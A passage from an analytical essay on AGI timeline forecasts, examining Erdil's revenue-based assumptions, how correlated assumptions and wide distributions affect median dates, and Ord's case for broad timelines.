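The effects of Erdil's assumptions are easier to separate. If Nvidia's revenue grows at a constant rate, he estimates seven to eight years until full automation of remote work. If the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling, the estimate rises to about 20 years. His separate comparison of chips with human brains also gives about 20 years. His doubts about software-only acceleration don't add any years, but they remove one reason to expect growth to speed up rather than slow down.

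Erdil expects powerful feedback loops through the wider economy, but only after AI has automated much of it, which is too late to bring his milestone forward. Forecasters with short timelines expect a loop to start earlier, inside AI companies.

His median is sensitive to how likely that earlier loop is. He gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold on nearly fixed hardware within a decade, and a 30% chance of full automation in the same period. Suppose, generously, that such a speed-up would always lead to full automation within the decade. His chance of reaching the milestone without it is then 22%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 is about 0.3. If he raised the 10% to *p*, his median would fall to ten years when

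$$p + (1-p) \times 0.22 = 0.5$$

which gives a *p* of about 36%. He could go on thinking a speed-up more likely to fail than to happen and still halve his timeline. The true effect would be smaller, because his milestone also requires chips and customers.

Erdil's past revisions give some sense of how stable his 20-year median is. In his podcast with Barnett, he recalls that before studying AI he might have put economic growth of 30% a year about 200 years away. His median for the automation of remote work fell from 40 years in 2023 to about 20 in 2025. The most important update in the podcast was about revenue. In 2023 he thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within a decade, and by 2025 he expected them to reach that range in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI together passed $30 billion a year in 2026.

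Barnett asked whether a forecaster whose updates all point the same way should "update all the way". In principle he should, because if he can predict his next revision, he should make it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias. That is fair, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates both moved later during 2025, so a series of revisions toward earlier dates doesn't guarantee another. But revenue growth, the evidence Erdil said he trusted most, has again beaten his expectations since April 2025.

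### Counting optimistic answers

*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* claims that three optimistic answers out of five put the median in the late 2020s and that two pessimistic ones push it past 2040, but it gives no derivation. Ten of the 32 possible sets of answers have three optimistic and two pessimistic answers, so the rule puts their median both in the late 2020s and past 2040.

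Counting answers also ignores how much each one moves the date. In the AI Futures Model, changing one input moved the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so a single pessimistic answer can push a forecast past 2040. But two pessimistic answers may barely change the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone can, without contradiction, forecast such a researcher for 2027 while doubting that a chip will soon earn $100,000 a year and expecting the remaining human tasks to hold back growth.

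The rule fits the people it describes. Erdil expects revenue growth to slow, doubts software-only acceleration and expects little value per chip, and his median was 2045. AI 2027 is optimistic about at least the first two questions and forecasts much earlier dates. But the post drew its five questions from the disagreement between these two camps, so the fit doesn't test the rule.

Correlation between the answers makes counting them even less useful. Suppose each of the five answers has a 50% chance of being optimistic. In the first case below, the answers are independent. In the second, they share a cause, such as how easily AI learns new kinds of work. Learning is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and each answer has an 80% chance of being optimistic if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. These numbers are also invented.

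| Optimistic answers | Independent answers | Answers with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 18.8% | 37.2% |
| 2 or 3 | 62.5% | 25.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 18.8% | 37.2% |

Each answer is as likely to be optimistic as before, but extreme combinations are now twice as likely. A forecaster who treats the questions as independent will overestimate the chance of a mix of optimistic and pessimistic answers, and so put too much probability on middling dates. Because the answers share a cause, one piece of evidence can also shift several of them at once. For instance, if a model learned a new office job from a few examples, a forecaster would raise their estimates of the value per chip, the pace of adoption and the chance of automating research.

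Some assumptions offset each other, which narrows the range of median dates. Fast progress makes a deliberate slowdown more likely, as the pauses of 2026 showed. Rapid growth in compute can also hold down revenue per chip, so an optimistic answer to the first question can lead to a pessimistic answer to the third.

### How much a median leaves out

A median date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, even when every assumption is written down. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, but his 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085.

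The long right tail comes partly from the way growth compounds. In the example with 12 doublings, acceleration shortens the steady-growth time by 19 months, but slowdown adds 38. If the three cases are equally likely, the median is 48 months and the mean is 54. For the same reason, a model run once with every input at its median can give a different date from the median of many simulations. News reports in early 2026 compared the most likely year in AI 2027 with the new model's output at median inputs, and so overstated how far the group had delayed its forecast.

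Ord shows in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that this width spreads Kokotajlo's forecast of AI that matches top experts across several US presidential terms, with a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

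He also argues that most people should hold a wider distribution than any one expert, because informed people have disagreed for years, many of them know things that others don't, and it is hard to tell whose judgement is best. He thinks a reader could reasonably average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose curves overlap far more than their medians suggest. This seems a sensible default for someone who hasn't studied the arguments, but it is weaker for someone who has, because evidence can settle some of the claims behind the disagreement, and the average leaves out everything learned in the three years since those forecasts.

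One reader replied to Forethought's essay that deferring to others made his distribution a bit wider, which moved his median later but also raised his probability of very short timelines. Another reader accepted much of the essay's argument but replied that most people should still plan for early dates, when safety work has more influence. Both views are compatible with a wide forecast, because the probability of an early date is a separate question from the value of preparing for it.

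The width of a forecast's distribution also affects how far new evidence moves its median. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030, a rise of about 11 percentage points a year. Ord gave about 20% within five years and 50% by 2038, a rise of about 4 points a year. Evidence that added five points to each curve near its median would bring Kokotajlo's date forward by about five months and Ord's by more than a year. Long forecasts can therefore move by more years than short ones even when both forecasters react to the evidence in the same way.

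More data won't necessarily narrow the forecasts. The AI Futures Project said a year of evidence should, on average, reduce its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, and probably would if progress stayed on course or sped up. But if AI progressed more slowly than expected, the remaining probability would spread over many later years, when compute and staff would be growing more slowly, and the group might become less certain.
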